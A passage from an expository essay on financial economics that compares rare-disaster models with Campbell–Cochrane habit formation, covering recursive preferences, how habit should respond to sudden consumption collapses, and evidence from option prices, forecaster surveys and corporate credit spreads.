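Wachter solved this problem with recursive preferences in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?* (2013). In standard utility, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike consuming more in some years than in others. Recursive preferences use γ only for risk and add a second number, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people postpone consumption when the interest rate rises. Under standard utility this elasticity has to equal 1/γ, so people who fear risk must also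 be very reluctant to postpone consumption. Wachter set γ to 3 and the elasticity to 1.

With an elasticity of 1, a greater chance of disaster lowers share prices as long as dividends fall by more than consumption in a disaster. Wachter assumed that dividends change by about 2.6 percent for each 1 percent change in consumption. The chance of a disaster in her model averages 3.55 percent a year, close to Barro and Ursúa's estimate. It varies over time, and any departure from the average takes nearly nine years to shrink by half.

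When the chance of disaster varies, share returns in the model have a standard deviation of nearly 20 percent a year, compared with about 18 percent in post-war American data. With a constant chance of disaster, share prices would move only with dividends, and the standard deviation in normal years would be about 5 percent. Low prices also tend to come before high returns in the model, as they do in the data, because prices are low and the premium is high when a disaster is more likely.

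Recursive preferences also add to the premium, because people with a γ of 3 and an elasticity of 1 dislike bad news about the future even when their present consumption has not changed. Shares lose value when a disaster becomes more likely, so investors want compensation for the risk of that loss as well as for the risk of disasters themselves.

Risk aversion stays at 3 in booms and slumps, while the amount of risk changes. Campbell and Cochrane's model instead keeps the amount of risk constant and lets risk aversion change. Both models can fit the same rise and fall of share prices. But the surplus consumption ratio, S, in Campbell and Cochrane's model can be calculated from published consumption figures, whereas there is no similar way to calculate the chance of a disaster that has not happened.

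### Slow disasters and recoveries

The premium formula assumes that a disaster happens in an instant, but the falls in Barro and Ursúa's data took between three and four years on average. Mehra and Prescott raised this objection against Rietz in 1988, and George Constantinides raised it against Barro and Ursúa in 2008.

Tsai and Wachter show that the premium depends heavily on whether a disaster is modeled as one sudden fall or several smaller ones. If γ is 10.5, a 1 percent chance of a sudden 25 percent fall, roughly the size of the Great Depression, gives a premium of 4.8 percent. Counting the Depression as four separate bad years instead, with a 4 percent chance of a 7 percent fall, reduces the premium to 0.31 percent.

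Barro had anticipated the problem and solved his model with periods of up to five years. The premium hardly changed, but each period still contained a whole disaster, so share prices and consumption reached their lowest points together. In reality, investors learn that a war has begun long before consumption reaches its lowest point.

Tsai and Wachter modelled a slow disaster, in which expected growth collapses at once and consumption then slides. Under standard utility with γ = 4, the premium on a claim to all consumption is 0.06 percent, the same as it would be without disasters. Consumption has not yet fallen when the bad news arrives, so marginal utility has not risen, and a loss on shares at that moment hurts no more than usual. Recursive preferences restore the premium because people who have them dislike the bad news itself. With an elasticity of 1 and dividends that respond three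 times as strongly as consumption, the premium is 4.2 percent. With an elasticity of 2, it is 6.9 percent.

This is a good reply, but it requires abandoning standard utility. The disaster explanation works for realistic disasters only if people care about more than current consumption when they price shares. γ keeps its meaning, since in a single gamble between permanently higher and permanently lower consumption it plays the same role under recursive preferences as under standard utility.

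Countries also recover from disasters. If consumption and dividends later return to their old path, a share is worth holding through the disaster, and its price should fall less. Barro and Ursúa roughly allowed for this by measuring falls in a smoothed trend of consumption instead of consumption itself. This reduced the number of disasters from 95 to 43 and raised the required γ from 3.5 to 4.5.

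*Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa, 2013) uses consumption data from 24 countries to estimate a model in which a country enters a disaster, stays in it for several years and then recovers about half of the fall in consumption. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursúa, 2012) also lists recoveries and gradual transitions among the features of richer disaster models. Disasters in the estimated model still produce a large premium, but a much smaller one than sudden and permanent disasters would, and matching the data takes a γ of about 6.4 together with an elasticity of 2. A γ between 6 and 7 therefore summarizes this evidence better than the 3.5 of the simple calculation, at least if past disasters are a fair guide to what investors fear.

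### Julliard and Ghosh's test

Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh asked in 2012 whether rare events can explain the equity premium, and answered "probably not". They estimated the probability of each kind of year from the data instead of assuming a particular distribution of disasters, so bad years could count for more than their share of the historical record. Standard utility still did not fit the returns on shares. With a low γ, the disasters on record were too small to explain the premium unless one struck every six to ten years.

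The United States had none of these rare disasters in the 65 years after World War II. Tsai and Wachter calculate that if disasters had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the probability of seeing none in that period would be about one in a thousand. Julliard and Ghosh argue that even if the world had the disasters needed to explain the equity premium, a sample as puzzling as the American one would be rare.

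Tsai and Wachter give the same answer here as they give to Constantinides. They argue that the test assumes standard utility, under which a fall spread over several years barely matters, and that the result would be different with recursive preferences and bad years that cluster together. This addresses the size of the disasters, but it does less to answer Julliard and Ghosh's further finding that disasters make it harder to explain why some shares return more than others. Nearly all shares do badly in a disaster, so differences in their exposure to consumption matter less.

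### Option prices

A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so a put on the share index that pays only after a steep fall works as insurance against a crash. Its price depends on how likely investors think a crash is and how much they would value money in one.

In *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options* (2011), David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin translated the prices of equity index options into a distribution of consumption growth and compared it with the one macroeconomists had estimated from international data. The option prices implied much smaller chances of extreme falls in consumption. Investors do pay for protection against crashes, but they seem to worry about more frequent and milder events than the wars that dominate Barro's data.

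The translation depends on a model, and theirs assumes a constant chance of disaster. Sang Byung Seo and Wachter later let that chance vary and found that the same international disasters were then consistent with option prices. In their model, much of an option's price reflects the possibility that the chance of disaster will rise and push share prices down, even if no disaster occurs. Option prices therefore do not rule out large disasters, but they are less useful for measuring how large the disasters are, because a price can reflect either a fall in consumption or a change in the chance of disaster. Models that also include habit have another way of fitting option prices.

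Using options and share futures, Tim Bollerslev and Viktor Todorov estimated that compensation for large, sudden falls in share prices made up about 5 percentage points of the premium on American shares from 1990 to 2008, according to LeCompte's *Fear of Disasters?*. But share prices can drop 20 percent in a few weeks with little effect on consumption, as they did in 1987, so not all of this compensation can be for consumption disasters.

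### Measuring the fear directly

An independent measure of the chance of disaster would be a better test, and Asaf Manela and Alan Moreira built one in 2017 from front-page articles in the *Wall Street Journal* going back to 1890. They trained it to recognise the words that appear when options are expensive, so they could estimate investors' worries for decades before such options existed. Their index was high during wars and financial crises and rose just before economic disasters. High values also came before high returns on shares, and coverage of war and government policy accounted for most of that connection. This supports Wachter's idea that the premium follows the risk of disaster. It is much weaker evidence about the average level of that risk, because the index measures expected volatility in the stock market.

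Recent work with options also suggests that disaster risk changes over time. *Taming Black Swans* (Hyland, 2026) finds that output and inflation both fall when option prices indicate a greater risk of very bad outcomes. In Hyland's model, a higher chance of disaster also substantially lowers the neutral interest rate, the real rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. This is the saving effect in Barro's calculation.

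In *Rare Disasters, Tail Aversion, and Asset Pricing Puzzles*, Meyerheim keeps standard utility but adds a separate dislike of the very worst outcomes, which he calls tail aversion. His model matches both the average return on shares and the low safe rate. 190researchblog reports in *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8 (Even If History Says 1‑in‑60)* that prices in the model imply a weight of about 13 percent a year on a major disaster, although the historical chance is about 1.7 percent.

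The 13 percent is the chance of a disaster multiplied by how much more a dollar is worth in one, not a belief about how often disasters happen, so the gap is not necessarily evidence of exaggerated fear. In Barro and Ursúa's calibration, which uses standard utility with γ = 3.5, a dollar is worth on average 3.9 times as much in a disaster. Multiplying that by their 3.6 percent chance of a disaster gives 14 percent. A weight of this size can therefore be explained without a special aversion to the worst outcomes.

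Forecasters' beliefs pose a harder challenge. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks American economists how likely they think different rates of GDP growth are. Naebi (2026) used the probability they gave to very bad growth as the chance of disaster in three standard models, including Barro's. The implied premium rises in crises, as it should, but it averages only about 3.3 percent, roughly half of the historical American premium, with similar results across the three models. Naebi describes the test as a conservative upper bound, so a stricter definition of disaster would make the gap larger.

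Forecasters may not be considering the disasters that investors fear. They usually predict growth over the next year or two, and few are likely to spend much time on the chance of losing a major war, which accounts for most of the premium in Barro and Ursúa's data. Naebi concludes that the models lack another source of risk or another mechanism, which is the natural interpretation if γ is fixed. But the premium is very sensitive to γ. In Barro and Ursúa's calibration, raising γ from 3 to 3.5 increases the premium from 3.2 to 4.9 percent, so a γ about one point higher could account for a gap of this size without any change in the forecasters' probabilities.

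## What happens to habit when consumption collapses suddenly?

Campbell and Cochrane built their model for small surprises. In a typical month of their calibration, consumption differs from its expected level by about 0.4 percent, and habit barely reacts. A sudden fall of 20 percent is about fifty times as large. Habit has to move during such a fall, but the original equations don't specify how.

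### Why habit cannot stay fixed

The simplest assumption is that habit stays fixed when consumption falls suddenly, since people need time to get used to having less. Suppose a household is at the steady state, with consumption C = 100 and habit X = 94.3. If its consumption falls to 95, the gap between consumption and habit shrinks from 5.7 to 0.7, and with γ = 2 its marginal utility is 66 times as high as before. If consumption falls by 5.7 percent, the gap closes. With γ = 2, utility is −1/(C − X) plus a constant, so it goes to minus infinity as the gap closes, and for larger falls the formula stops making sense.

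In conventional habit models, habit is a weighted sum of past consumption, and a large enough sudden fall in consumption makes utility minus infinity. Even a one in a billion chance of such a fall would then make average utility minus infinity, however much consumption grew in the other outcomes, so the model could not usefully compare risks that include one. Ljungqvist and Uhlig (2009), in *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation*, compared a conventional model with the Campbell–Cochrane model and could not calculate the conventional model's utility for any one-month fall larger than 5.7 percent. All 95 falls in Barro and Ursúa's consumption data were larger than that, but they took 3.6 years on average, which gives even a slow habit time to fall part of the way with consumption.

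Under Campbell and Cochrane's rule for log S, habit also falls when consumption collapses, so consumption never drops to the level of habit. Habit hardly moves near the steady state, but they show that as S approaches zero, a further 1 percent fall in consumption lowers habit by almost 1 percent.

### The two rules

In the monthly model, the sensitivity function λ depends on S at the start of the month. If consumption drifts down over many months, λ rises as consumption gets closer to habit. If the whole fall happens within one month, λ stays at its starting value. The continuous-time version updates λ at every instant, but it assumes that consumption never jumps.

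Campbell and Cochrane (2015), in *The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction*, set out two ways of adding jumps. Below, c is log consumption, s is log S, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean just before and just after the fall. The fixed-sensitivity rule applies the starting value of λ to the whole fall:

s₁ − s₀ = λ(s₀) × (c₁ − c₀)

The continuous rule treats the jump as a very fast slide. It divides the fall into tiny steps and recalculates λ after each one, which gives

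∫ ds/λ(s), taken from s₀ to s₁, = c₁ − c₀

For the λ in this model, the integral works out as

c₁ − c₀ = −S̄² × [λ(s₁) − λ(s₀) + log(λ(s₁)/λ(s₀))]

(The version printed in the 2015 article has the wrong sign and gives the logarithm the wrong weight.)

Cochrane (2015), in *Jumps and diffusions*, explains the difference with a simpler example. Suppose y starts at 1 and changes by y times the change in x. If x jumps by 1 and the starting value of y applies to the whole jump, y ends at 2. If x instead makes two jumps of 0.5, y goes to 1.5 and then to 2.25. Under the continuous rule, y ends at about 2.72 however the jump is divided.

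Cochrane wrote that he had asked several experts in continuous-time methods and none had come across the issue. Mathematicians have names for the two rules, which *Computing rare events in Lévy-driven systems via optimal control* (2026) describes. The Itô interpretation uses the state just before a jump, and the Marcus interpretation lets the state move during it. An ordinary step-by-step simulation follows the Itô interpretation even when a step contains a large jump, so the monthly habit model has the fixed-sensitivity rule built in.

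When shocks are small and continuous, choosing between the Itô and Stratonovich interpretations only adds a small trend, which a modeller can correct for. Bianucci and Mannella (2026), in *Itô versus Stratonovich for shot noise with state-dependent amplitude*, show that with jumps the results differ by a definite amount at each jump, which no adjustment to the trend can remove. They also note that the Marcus result is the same for any path a very fast movement takes, as long as the total distance is the same.

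### A 20 percent fall

Suppose consumption falls from 100 to 80 too quickly for S to drift noticeably back towards its steady state. Log consumption falls by 0.223. At the steady state λ is 16.5, so under the fixed-sensitivity rule log S falls by 16.5 × 0.223, or 3.69. S therefore drops from 0.057 to 0.0014, and effective risk aversion, γ/S, rises from 35 to about 1,400. Marginal utility is multiplied by about 2,500, compared with 1.56 under standard utility with γ = 2.

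The continuous rule gives far more extreme results. As consumption falls, λ rises from 16.5 to about 84, so each further percent fall lowers log S by more than the last. Log S falls by 11.1 in total, S drops to 0.00000084, and effective risk aversion reaches about 2.4 million. Marginal utility becomes 7.2 billion times as high.

The next table divides the same 20 percent fall into equal steps and applies the fixed-sensitivity rule to each, again ignoring drift.

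| Number of steps | S afterwards | Effective risk aversion | Marginal utility multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed-sensitivity rule) | 0.0014 | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.00015 | 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 4 | 0.000019 | 110,000 | 14 million |
| 12 | 0.0000027 | 730,000 | 680 million |
| Unlimited (continuous rule) | 0.00000084 | 2.4 million | 7.2 billion |

Splitting the fall in two makes the result about a hundred times worse, but for ordinary surprises the choice of rule hardly matters. This table shows how much marginal utility rises after falls of different sizes from the steady state, with γ = 2.

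| Fall in consumption | Standard utility | Habit fully fixed | Fixed-sensitivity rule | Continuous rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.02 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| 5 percent | 1.11 | 66 | 6.0 | 13 |
| 10 percent | 1.23 | undefined | 40 | 1,100 |
| 20 percent | 1.56 | undefined | 2,500 | 7.2 billion |

Under both rules, habit falls about 15 percent, from 94.3 to just below 80. It falls less than consumption because most of the gap between them closes first. After that, the two fall almost one for one. Someone who used to spend $100,000 a year, $5,700 of it above habit, now spends $80,000. Of that, $114 is above habit under the fixed-sensitivity rule and seven cents under the continuous rule.

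It is hard to believe that anyone with $80,000 a year feels this way. Habit has adjusted enough to keep utility finite, but not enough to leave people comfortable. For larger falls, the numbers become meaningless. Halving consumption multiplies marginal utility by about 37 billion under the fixed-sensitivity rule and by a 74-digit number under the continuous rule.

These figures come from using λ far outside the range for which Campbell and Cochrane designed it. They chose its square-root shape to keep the interest rate constant, and set its parameters using years in which consumption never fell by close to 20 percent. The shape could be roughly right for recessions but badly wrong for a collapse. The results also depend on the starting point. At the top of a boom λ is zero, so a sudden fall leaves S unchanged under either rule.

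### The recovery

After the fall, log S moves back towards its steady state with its usual half-life of about five years. S recovers even if consumption never returns to its old path, because habit grows slightly more slowly than consumption until the gap between them returns to normal. In the table, consumption grows at its average rate from the new, lower level, with no further surprises.

| Years after the fall | Effective risk aversion, fixed-sensitivity rule | Effective risk aversion, continuous rule |
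|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 2.4 million |
| 5 | 220 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 88 | 560 |
| 20 | 44 | 70 |

Because the half-life applies to the logarithm, most of the fall in S^(−γ) comes early. Effective risk aversion still takes 12 years to fall to 70, twice its steady-state value, under the fixed-sensitivity rule, and 20 years under the continuous rule. A collapse therefore leaves people unusually afraid of further losses for a decade or more.

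If consumption bounces back quickly instead, S retraces its path under the continuous rule and ends where it began. Under the fixed-sensitivity rule, λ is much higher at the bottom than it was at the top, so the rebound raises S by more than the fall lowered it, leaving people better off than if consumption had never fallen.

### Can destroying consumption make people better off?

Ljungqvist and Uhlig discovered this effect by asking what a benevolent government would do if its citizens had Campbell–Cochrane preferences and it could only throw consumption away. They found that if the government made everyone cut consumption by 10 percent for one month each year, people would gain as much as from a permanent 16 percent increase in consumption. (If the economy starts at the steady state, the gain is 13 percent.)

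People gain from a brief cut in consumption because habit falls sharply when consumption recovers. Suppose consumption drops from 100 to 90 and returns to 100 a month later. Habit first falls from 94.3 to about 89, which is reasonable, but then drops to about 54 as consumption rises again. Consumption is then about 46 units above habit instead of 5.7, and this benefit fades only slowly over the following years.

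Ljungqvist and Uhlig also found that a 5 percent fast once a year raises welfare by the equivalent of about 9 percent of consumption, and a 10 percent fast once a decade raises it by 13 percent. A yearly 20 percent fast lowers welfare by 8 percent on average, because the month itself becomes too painful. When they solved for the best policy in an economy without random shocks, the government destroyed consumption for a few months about every 25 years, sometimes raising S to around nine million. Any S above one means that habit is negative, which has no sensible interpretation.

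These results contradict two statements in the 1999 article, that habit never moves in the opposite direction to consumption and that more consumption is always good for society. Campbell and Cochrane proved both statements only for very small changes in consumption. In the monthly model, even a one-time loss of slightly more than 0.07 percent of a month's consumption raises welfare. Even in simulations without any fasting, habit moved in the opposite direction to consumption in about a quarter of the months with above-average growth. Ljungqvist and Uhlig add that people with an internal habit would choose to fast on their own, so Campbell and Cochrane's calculations for internal habit need rechecking.

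Campbell and Cochrane confirmed the gain from destroying consumption, then showed that it easily disappears. They simulated the same model in daily steps, with consumption falling a little each day for 30 days and then rising for 30 days to where it started. λ now changed every day, and destroying consumption was always harmful. The gain returns if the government destroys consumption for a single day, and disappears again if λ is updated every hour. In continuous time without jumps there is no gain, as Ljungqvist and Uhlig had suspected.

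Bianucci and Mannella's work helps explain why. They prove that under the Marcus interpretation no jump can carry a variable past a point where its sensitivity is zero, whereas under the Itô interpretation a large enough jump can. In the habit model, the sensitivity λ is zero at the maximum S of 0.094. The continuous rule keeps S below that maximum, but under the fixed-sensitivity rule the rebound from a 10 percent fast takes it to 0.46. Ljungqvist and Uhlig's gains depend on reaching levels of S that the continuous-time model rules out.

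Each side is right about a different version of the model. Ljungqvist and Uhlig show that nobody should use the monthly version to judge the welfare effects of sudden changes in consumption. Campbell and Cochrane show that the odd result comes from holding λ fixed while consumption changes, and that it disappears if λ is updated throughout. They also note that the choice of rule makes no difference to the asset prices the model was built to explain, so we cannot use those prices to decide which rule is right.

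### Which rule suits a collapse?

Both rules are mathematically valid, and Campbell and Cochrane say the choice depends on the situation. For example, if share prices can crash faster than investors can sell, a model should hold investors' positions fixed during the crash, even if that bankrupts some of them. For habit they prefer the continuous rule, because habit already moves at the same moment as consumption in their model and they see little reason why consumption should be able to move faster than S. They also note that under the fixed-sensitivity rule, a government could make everyone better off by cutting off the electricity for a millisecond.

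This is a good argument against the fixed-sensitivity rule when consumption recovers at once. It is less convincing for a fall that lasts, because the continuous rule then makes the increase in marginal utility nearly three million times larger. In an earlier draft of the reply, Campbell and Cochrane asked, "Do habits adjust while the house is burning down?" They decided that they did not need to answer because one reasonable version of the model was enough to remove the puzzle, but anyone using the model to value a collapse does need an answer.

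Most past disasters were slow enough for λ to change while consumption was falling, which favours the continuous rule or something close to it. A slower fall can leave S lower than a sudden fall of the same size. If consumption falls by 20 percent over three years, for example, S drops to roughly 0.0000001 in the continuous-time model. S has time to drift back towards normal, but people also miss three years of expected growth, which the model counts as a further loss.

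The draft also warns against taking any of the model's policy implications seriously, as advice or as criticism. Other models, including some based on debt or on differences between investors, produce similar changes in risk aversion but have very different implications for welfare, and one could add any function of total consumption to people's utility without changing asset prices. The figures of 2,500 and 7.2 billion are therefore the results of extending one formula in two ways to a fall much larger than any it was fitted to, not estimates of how much people would suffer in a collapse.

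## What do models with both habit and disasters find?

Campbell and Cochrane did not have to price a 20 percent fall in consumption, because such a fall is practically impossible in their model. In a model with both habit and disasters, share prices depend on how habit responds to a large fall, so observed share prices can rule out some responses.

Habit or disasters alone can produce an equity premium, but a model with both needs less of each. The disaster premium depends on the chance of a disaster, how much marginal utility rises in one and how far share prices fall. Habit increases the last two, so a smaller disaster can produce the same premium. Habit models without disasters lack sudden crashes, so investors in them have little reason to pay for insurance against a crash next month.

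### Du's habit process

The economist Du Du joined the two in a working paper, *How Bad Will the Potential Economic Disasters Be?* (2008). Consumption grows with small surprises, as in Campbell and Cochrane's model, but each year there is also a small, constant chance that it drops by a fixed percentage all at once. Habit follows a rule that Lior Menzly, Tano Santos and Pietro Veronesi proposed in 2004. It is simplest when γ = 1, so that utility is the logarithm of consumption above habit and effective risk aversion is 1/S. Writing G for 1/S, the rule is:

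change in G = k × (Ḡ − G) × time − α × (G − G_min) × surprise in log consumption

The first term pulls risk aversion back towards its average, Ḡ, at speed k. The second raises it when consumption is lower than expected, by an amount that depends on α. G never falls below G_min.

If log consumption suddenly drops by J, risk aversion rises by this factor:

G after / G before = 1 + α × (1 − G_min/G) × J

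Under Campbell and Cochrane's rule, the logarithm of S changes in proportion to the size of a surprise, so the effect on 1/S grows exponentially. Here, 1/S itself changes in proportion to the surprise. The two rules differ little for small falls in consumption but enormously for large ones.

*Rare Disasters and Credit Market Puzzles* (Christoffersen, Du and Elkamhi, 2013) uses this rule with an average risk aversion of 34, a minimum of 20 and an α of 39.4. When risk aversion starts at its average, a 1 percent fall in consumption raises it to 39.5, much like the rise from 35 to 41 in Campbell and Cochrane's model. A 15 percent fall raises it to 123 and multiplies marginal utility by 4.3. In Campbell and Cochrane's model, the same fall multiplies marginal utility by about 300 under the fixed-sensitivity rule and by about 770,000 under the continuous rule.

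Part of this mildness comes from treating the fall as a single jump, with the response fixed at its value just before the fall. A 15 percent fall multiplies marginal utility by 4.3 if it happens in a single jump, by about 80 if it is divided into twelve equal steps, and by about 290 if it is divided into infinitely many. The problem of the two rules therefore remains, though the gap between them is much smaller.

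Share prices fall much further than consumption. If dividends equal consumption, investors at average risk aversion pay $25 for each dollar of annual dividends. After the 15 percent fall in consumption, they pay $10.50, and dividends are also 15 percent lower, so shares lose 64 percent of their value.

### The volatility smirk

Traders usually quote an option's price as an implied volatility, which is the volatility of share returns at which the standard pricing formula, Black–Scholes, gives the option's actual price. The formula assumes that share prices never jump. If that were true, all options on an index with the same expiry date would have the same implied volatility. Since the crash of October 1987, however, put options that pay only after a steep fall have had a higher implied volatility than options to trade at today's price. Economists call this pattern the volatility smirk because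 it looks like a lopsided smile on a graph of implied volatility against the option's fixed price. The smirk measures the extra price of insurance against a crash.

In the working paper, Du measures the smirk as the implied volatility of 30-day S&P 500 puts with strike prices 8 percent below the current index level, minus that of 30-day options with strike prices at the index level.

| Data or model | Smirk (percentage points) |
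|---|---|
| S&P 500 options, 1988–2005 | 10.4 |
| Barro's disasters, no habit | over 18 |
| The same disasters at half the size | about 13 |
| Menzly, Santos and Veronesi's habit, no disasters | 3.1 |
| Campbell and Cochrane's habit, no disasters | inverted |

Disasters large enough to explain the equity premium make crash insurance far too expensive. Habit alone makes it too cheap, because a deep put pays only after a large fall within a month, which small surprises rarely produce. In Campbell and Cochrane's model, crash insurance costs less than ordinary options, which is consistent with Wachter's finding that accurate solutions of that model produce no negative skewness in returns. Du tried other parameters for both habit models while keeping the equity premium realistic, and the smirk never exceeded 6 points.

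Disasters without habit also fail to explain the price of ordinary options. Share prices in such a model hardly move between disasters, yet options with a strike price at the current index level had an average implied volatility of 18.7 percent. When Du added a 10 percent fall in consumption once a century to Menzly, Santos and Veronesi's habit model, the model's implied volatility for these options stayed above 16 percent and the smirk rose from 3.1 to 4.3 points. Doubling either the size or the chance of the fall raised the smirk to about 5.5 points.

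The comparison holds the chance of disaster constant, unlike Seo and Wachter's model, which fits option prices without habit.

### How large a disaster do option prices imply?

Du then chose values for eight parameters, six describing preferences and two describing disasters, so that the model matched twelve averages in the data as closely as possible. Nine were average option prices from 1996 to 2005, and the other three were the average dividend yield, equity premium and safe interest rate. The results depend somewhat on how dividends behave.

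| Dividends | Years between disasters | Fall in consumption (%) | Fall in share prices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to consumption | 50 | 17.6 | 56 |
| Separate from consumption | 64 | 13.5 | 36 |
| A varying share of consumption | 36 | 15.0 | 51 |

In the first version, disasters and habit both contribute to the equity premium, which is 6 percent. Effective risk aversion averages about 22, roughly half of what Du calculates for Campbell and Cochrane's model.

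The estimates are imprecise. In the first version, the range within two standard errors of 17.6 percent runs from no fall to a fall of about a third. The third version's range is narrower, at roughly 8 to 21 percent. A statistical test rejects all three versions at the 1 percent level. The first version matches the smirk almost exactly but puts implied volatility about 7 points too low for all the options, which Du attributes to the unusual volatility of the dot-com years. More encouragingly, when Du fed actual consumption from 1988 to 2005 into the model, the predicted smirk had a correlation of 0.49 with the real one, even though the model had been fitted only to averages.

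Du considers these disasters more plausible than Barro's and compares them with the worst single year of the Great Depression, when American consumption fell by 9.9 percent. But a disaster in the model is a complete event, so the better comparison is with the whole fall in consumption. In Barro and Ursúa's data, that was about 21 percent for the United States in the Depression and 22 percent for the average disaster. On that basis, the disasters implied by option prices are somewhat smaller than those in the historical record.

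The predicted crashes are harder to reconcile with history. Shares in the model lose about three times as much as consumption. Du points to the American crashes of 1929, when shares lost 44 percent within a month, and 1987, when they lost 23 percent in a day. No consumption disaster followed the 1987 crash, and the median change in share prices in Barro and Ursúa's disasters was a drop of only 17 percent.

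The published article, *General equilibrium pricing of options with habit formation and event risks* (Du, 2011), presents the model as an explanation of option prices rather than a way to measure disasters. It also attributes more of the smirk to habit. The working paper infers the size of disasters from option prices, which relies on habit raising the equity premium while barely affecting the smirk. In the article, habit magnifies consumption shocks, which creates both the extra volatility and the large reward for crash risk that together produce the smirk. A steep smirk could then come from a large fall in consumption or from a modest one that habit magnifies. The working paper's estimate of 13.5 to 17.6 percent is therefore only as reliable as its habit process.

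### Credit spreads

Corporate bonds offer another test. A credit spread is the extra yield a company's bonds pay because it might default, and for safe companies it is much larger than the average loss from default. Christoffersen and colleagues used historical default rates for companies rated Baa, the lowest investment-grade rating. About 0.37 percent of these companies default each year, and lenders lose an average of 59 percent when one does, so the expected loss is about 0.2 percentage points a year. From 2001 to 2010, insurance against default by such companies cost 1.07 percentage points a year.

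Their explanation is that safe companies default when investors value money most. In their model, consumption has a 2 percent chance each year of falling by 15 percent. They chose 15 percent because historical disasters averaged about 30 percent and countries recovered about half of the loss. In their main calibration, investment-grade companies default only in these disasters, when a dollar is worth about four times as much as usual. Lenders also recover less from a default when the economy is weak.

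The next table shows how much each ingredient adds to the yield gap between five-year bonds rated Baa and those rated Aaa, the safest rating. All four versions of the model include disasters.

| Version | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Constant risk aversion, constant loss per default | 0.23 |
| Constant risk aversion, varying loss | 0.36 |
| Habit, constant loss | 0.50 |
| Habit, varying loss | 1.07 |
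| Market data, 2001–2010 | 0.89 |

When they fed actual consumption data into the full model, it gave an average gap of 1.29 points for 1919 to 2010, compared with 1.26 in the data. The close match is a success for the model because they did not fit any parameter to bond or option prices. The equity premium of 5.9 percent doesn't count as a success, because they chose α to produce it.

The default rates, however, come from 1970 to 2008, when American consumption suffered no disaster. If safe companies defaulted only in disasters, none would have defaulted in those years. Christoffersen and colleagues also tested a version in which some defaults happen independently of the economy. It matches the cost of insuring Baa companies if these defaults make up about 5 percent of all Baa defaults. But nearly all defaults in that version still depend on disasters, and none occurred in the years when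 the default rates were measured.

The same model reproduces the volatility smirk. Without disasters, the smirk is very small and the credit spread is less than a fifth of its actual size. Both rise with the size of the disaster and reach realistic levels at a fall of about 15 percent.

Credit spreads are always wider in worse times, while the smirk is steeper in better times over much of the range of S. When S is low, people pay more for crash insurance, but ordinary volatility is also higher, so crashes are a smaller part of the total risk. These different patterns may be why earlier studies disagreed about whether the smirk and credit spreads move together. The later published version, *Rare Disasters, Credit, and Option Market Puzzles* (2017), extends the results to riskier corporate bonds and to securities backed by pools of debt.

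### Fear of crashes without disasters

Habit can also produce a fear of crashes if recessions raise the risk of further large falls in consumption. *Asset Return Dynamics under Habits and Bad-Environment Good-Environment Fundamentals* (Bekaert and Engstrom, 2015) uses a habit close to Campbell and Cochrane's but changes the shocks to consumption. Each month brings a good shock, which is occasionally very large and positive, and a bad shock, which is occasionally very large and negative. A bad shock lowers consumption, raises risk aversion and increases the likely size of later bad shocks. This last effect halves in about seven months.

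Bekaert and Engstrom found some direct evidence for this pattern by comparing quarters that followed very high option-implied volatility with quarters that followed very low volatility. After high volatility, the 5th percentile of consumption growth was 2.4 percentage points lower, at an annual rate, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Their option data begin in 1990, so they estimated earlier volatility from other market data. Campbell and Cochrane's model cannot explain such a shift, because consumption risk is constant in it.

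Bekaert and Engstrom then compared their model with a version of the habit model that has ordinary, normally distributed surprises.

| Statistic | Data, 1958–2013 | Normal surprises | Skewed surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity premium (%) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Volatility of excess returns (%) | 14.8 | 14.9 | 17.0 |
| Skewness of returns | −0.70 | 0.00 | −1.55 |
| Skewness implied by option prices | −1.35 | 0.01 | −1.74 |
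| Correlation of returns with consumption growth | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Adding skewed surprises to the habit model produces the crashes that habit alone does not, but the crashes are too severe. Returns are far too closely linked to consumption with or without the skewed surprises.

None of this requires disasters like Barro's. In the estimated model, the chance that consumption shrinks by 3.4 percent in a quarter is about two in a million. Bekaert and Engstrom conclude that American data look like persistent recessions, not brief disasters. Their data begin in 1958, so they include no Depression or world war, and investors may fear one anyway. But the model shows that crash insurance can be expensive even if investors have no such fear.

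### What prices say about a collapse

Disasters can also have a large effect on prices in models without habit. *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing* (2026) assumes standard utility and models an economy that enters disasters and recovers from them. With illustrative but historically motivated numbers, disasters account for roughly 95 percent of today's price of a fixed payment due in 25 years.

Models with habit and either disasters or skewed surprises explain more kinds of prices, but they have more parameters. Campbell and Cochrane's basic model has five. The table counts the parameters in each model, including those taken from consumption data or earlier work. It also shows how much a sudden 15 percent fall in consumption multiplies marginal utility. This calculation starts from the long-run average or steady state and keeps habit's sensitivity fixed during the fall.

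| Model | Parameters | Marginal utility multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Du's working paper, first version | 10 | 3.4 |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | 14 | 4.3 |
| Campbell and Cochrane | 5 | 300 |
| Bekaert and Engstrom | 13 | 6,700 |

All four models were fitted to roughly the same equity premium, but their figures for how painful a collapse would be differ by a factor of about two thousand. The two highest figures come from models in which a collapse almost never happens, so none of the prices those models were fitted to depend on it.

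If a sudden fall in consumption has a realistic chance of happening, asset prices limit how painful it can be. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a 15 percent fall, and that it multiplies marginal utility by 300, as in Campbell and Cochrane's model. The disaster premium formula then implies that shares would have to return about 89 percentage points a year more than safe assets, even if share prices fell no further than consumption. The premium would drop to 6 points only if the fall happened less than once in 700 years. Either investors think sudden disasters are much rarer than the historical record suggests, or habit responds to them far less than Campbell and Cochrane's formula implies. Christoffersen and colleagues found the same limit when they added disasters to Menzly, Santos and Veronesi's model. They had to cut α from 79 to 39 to keep the equity premium realistic.

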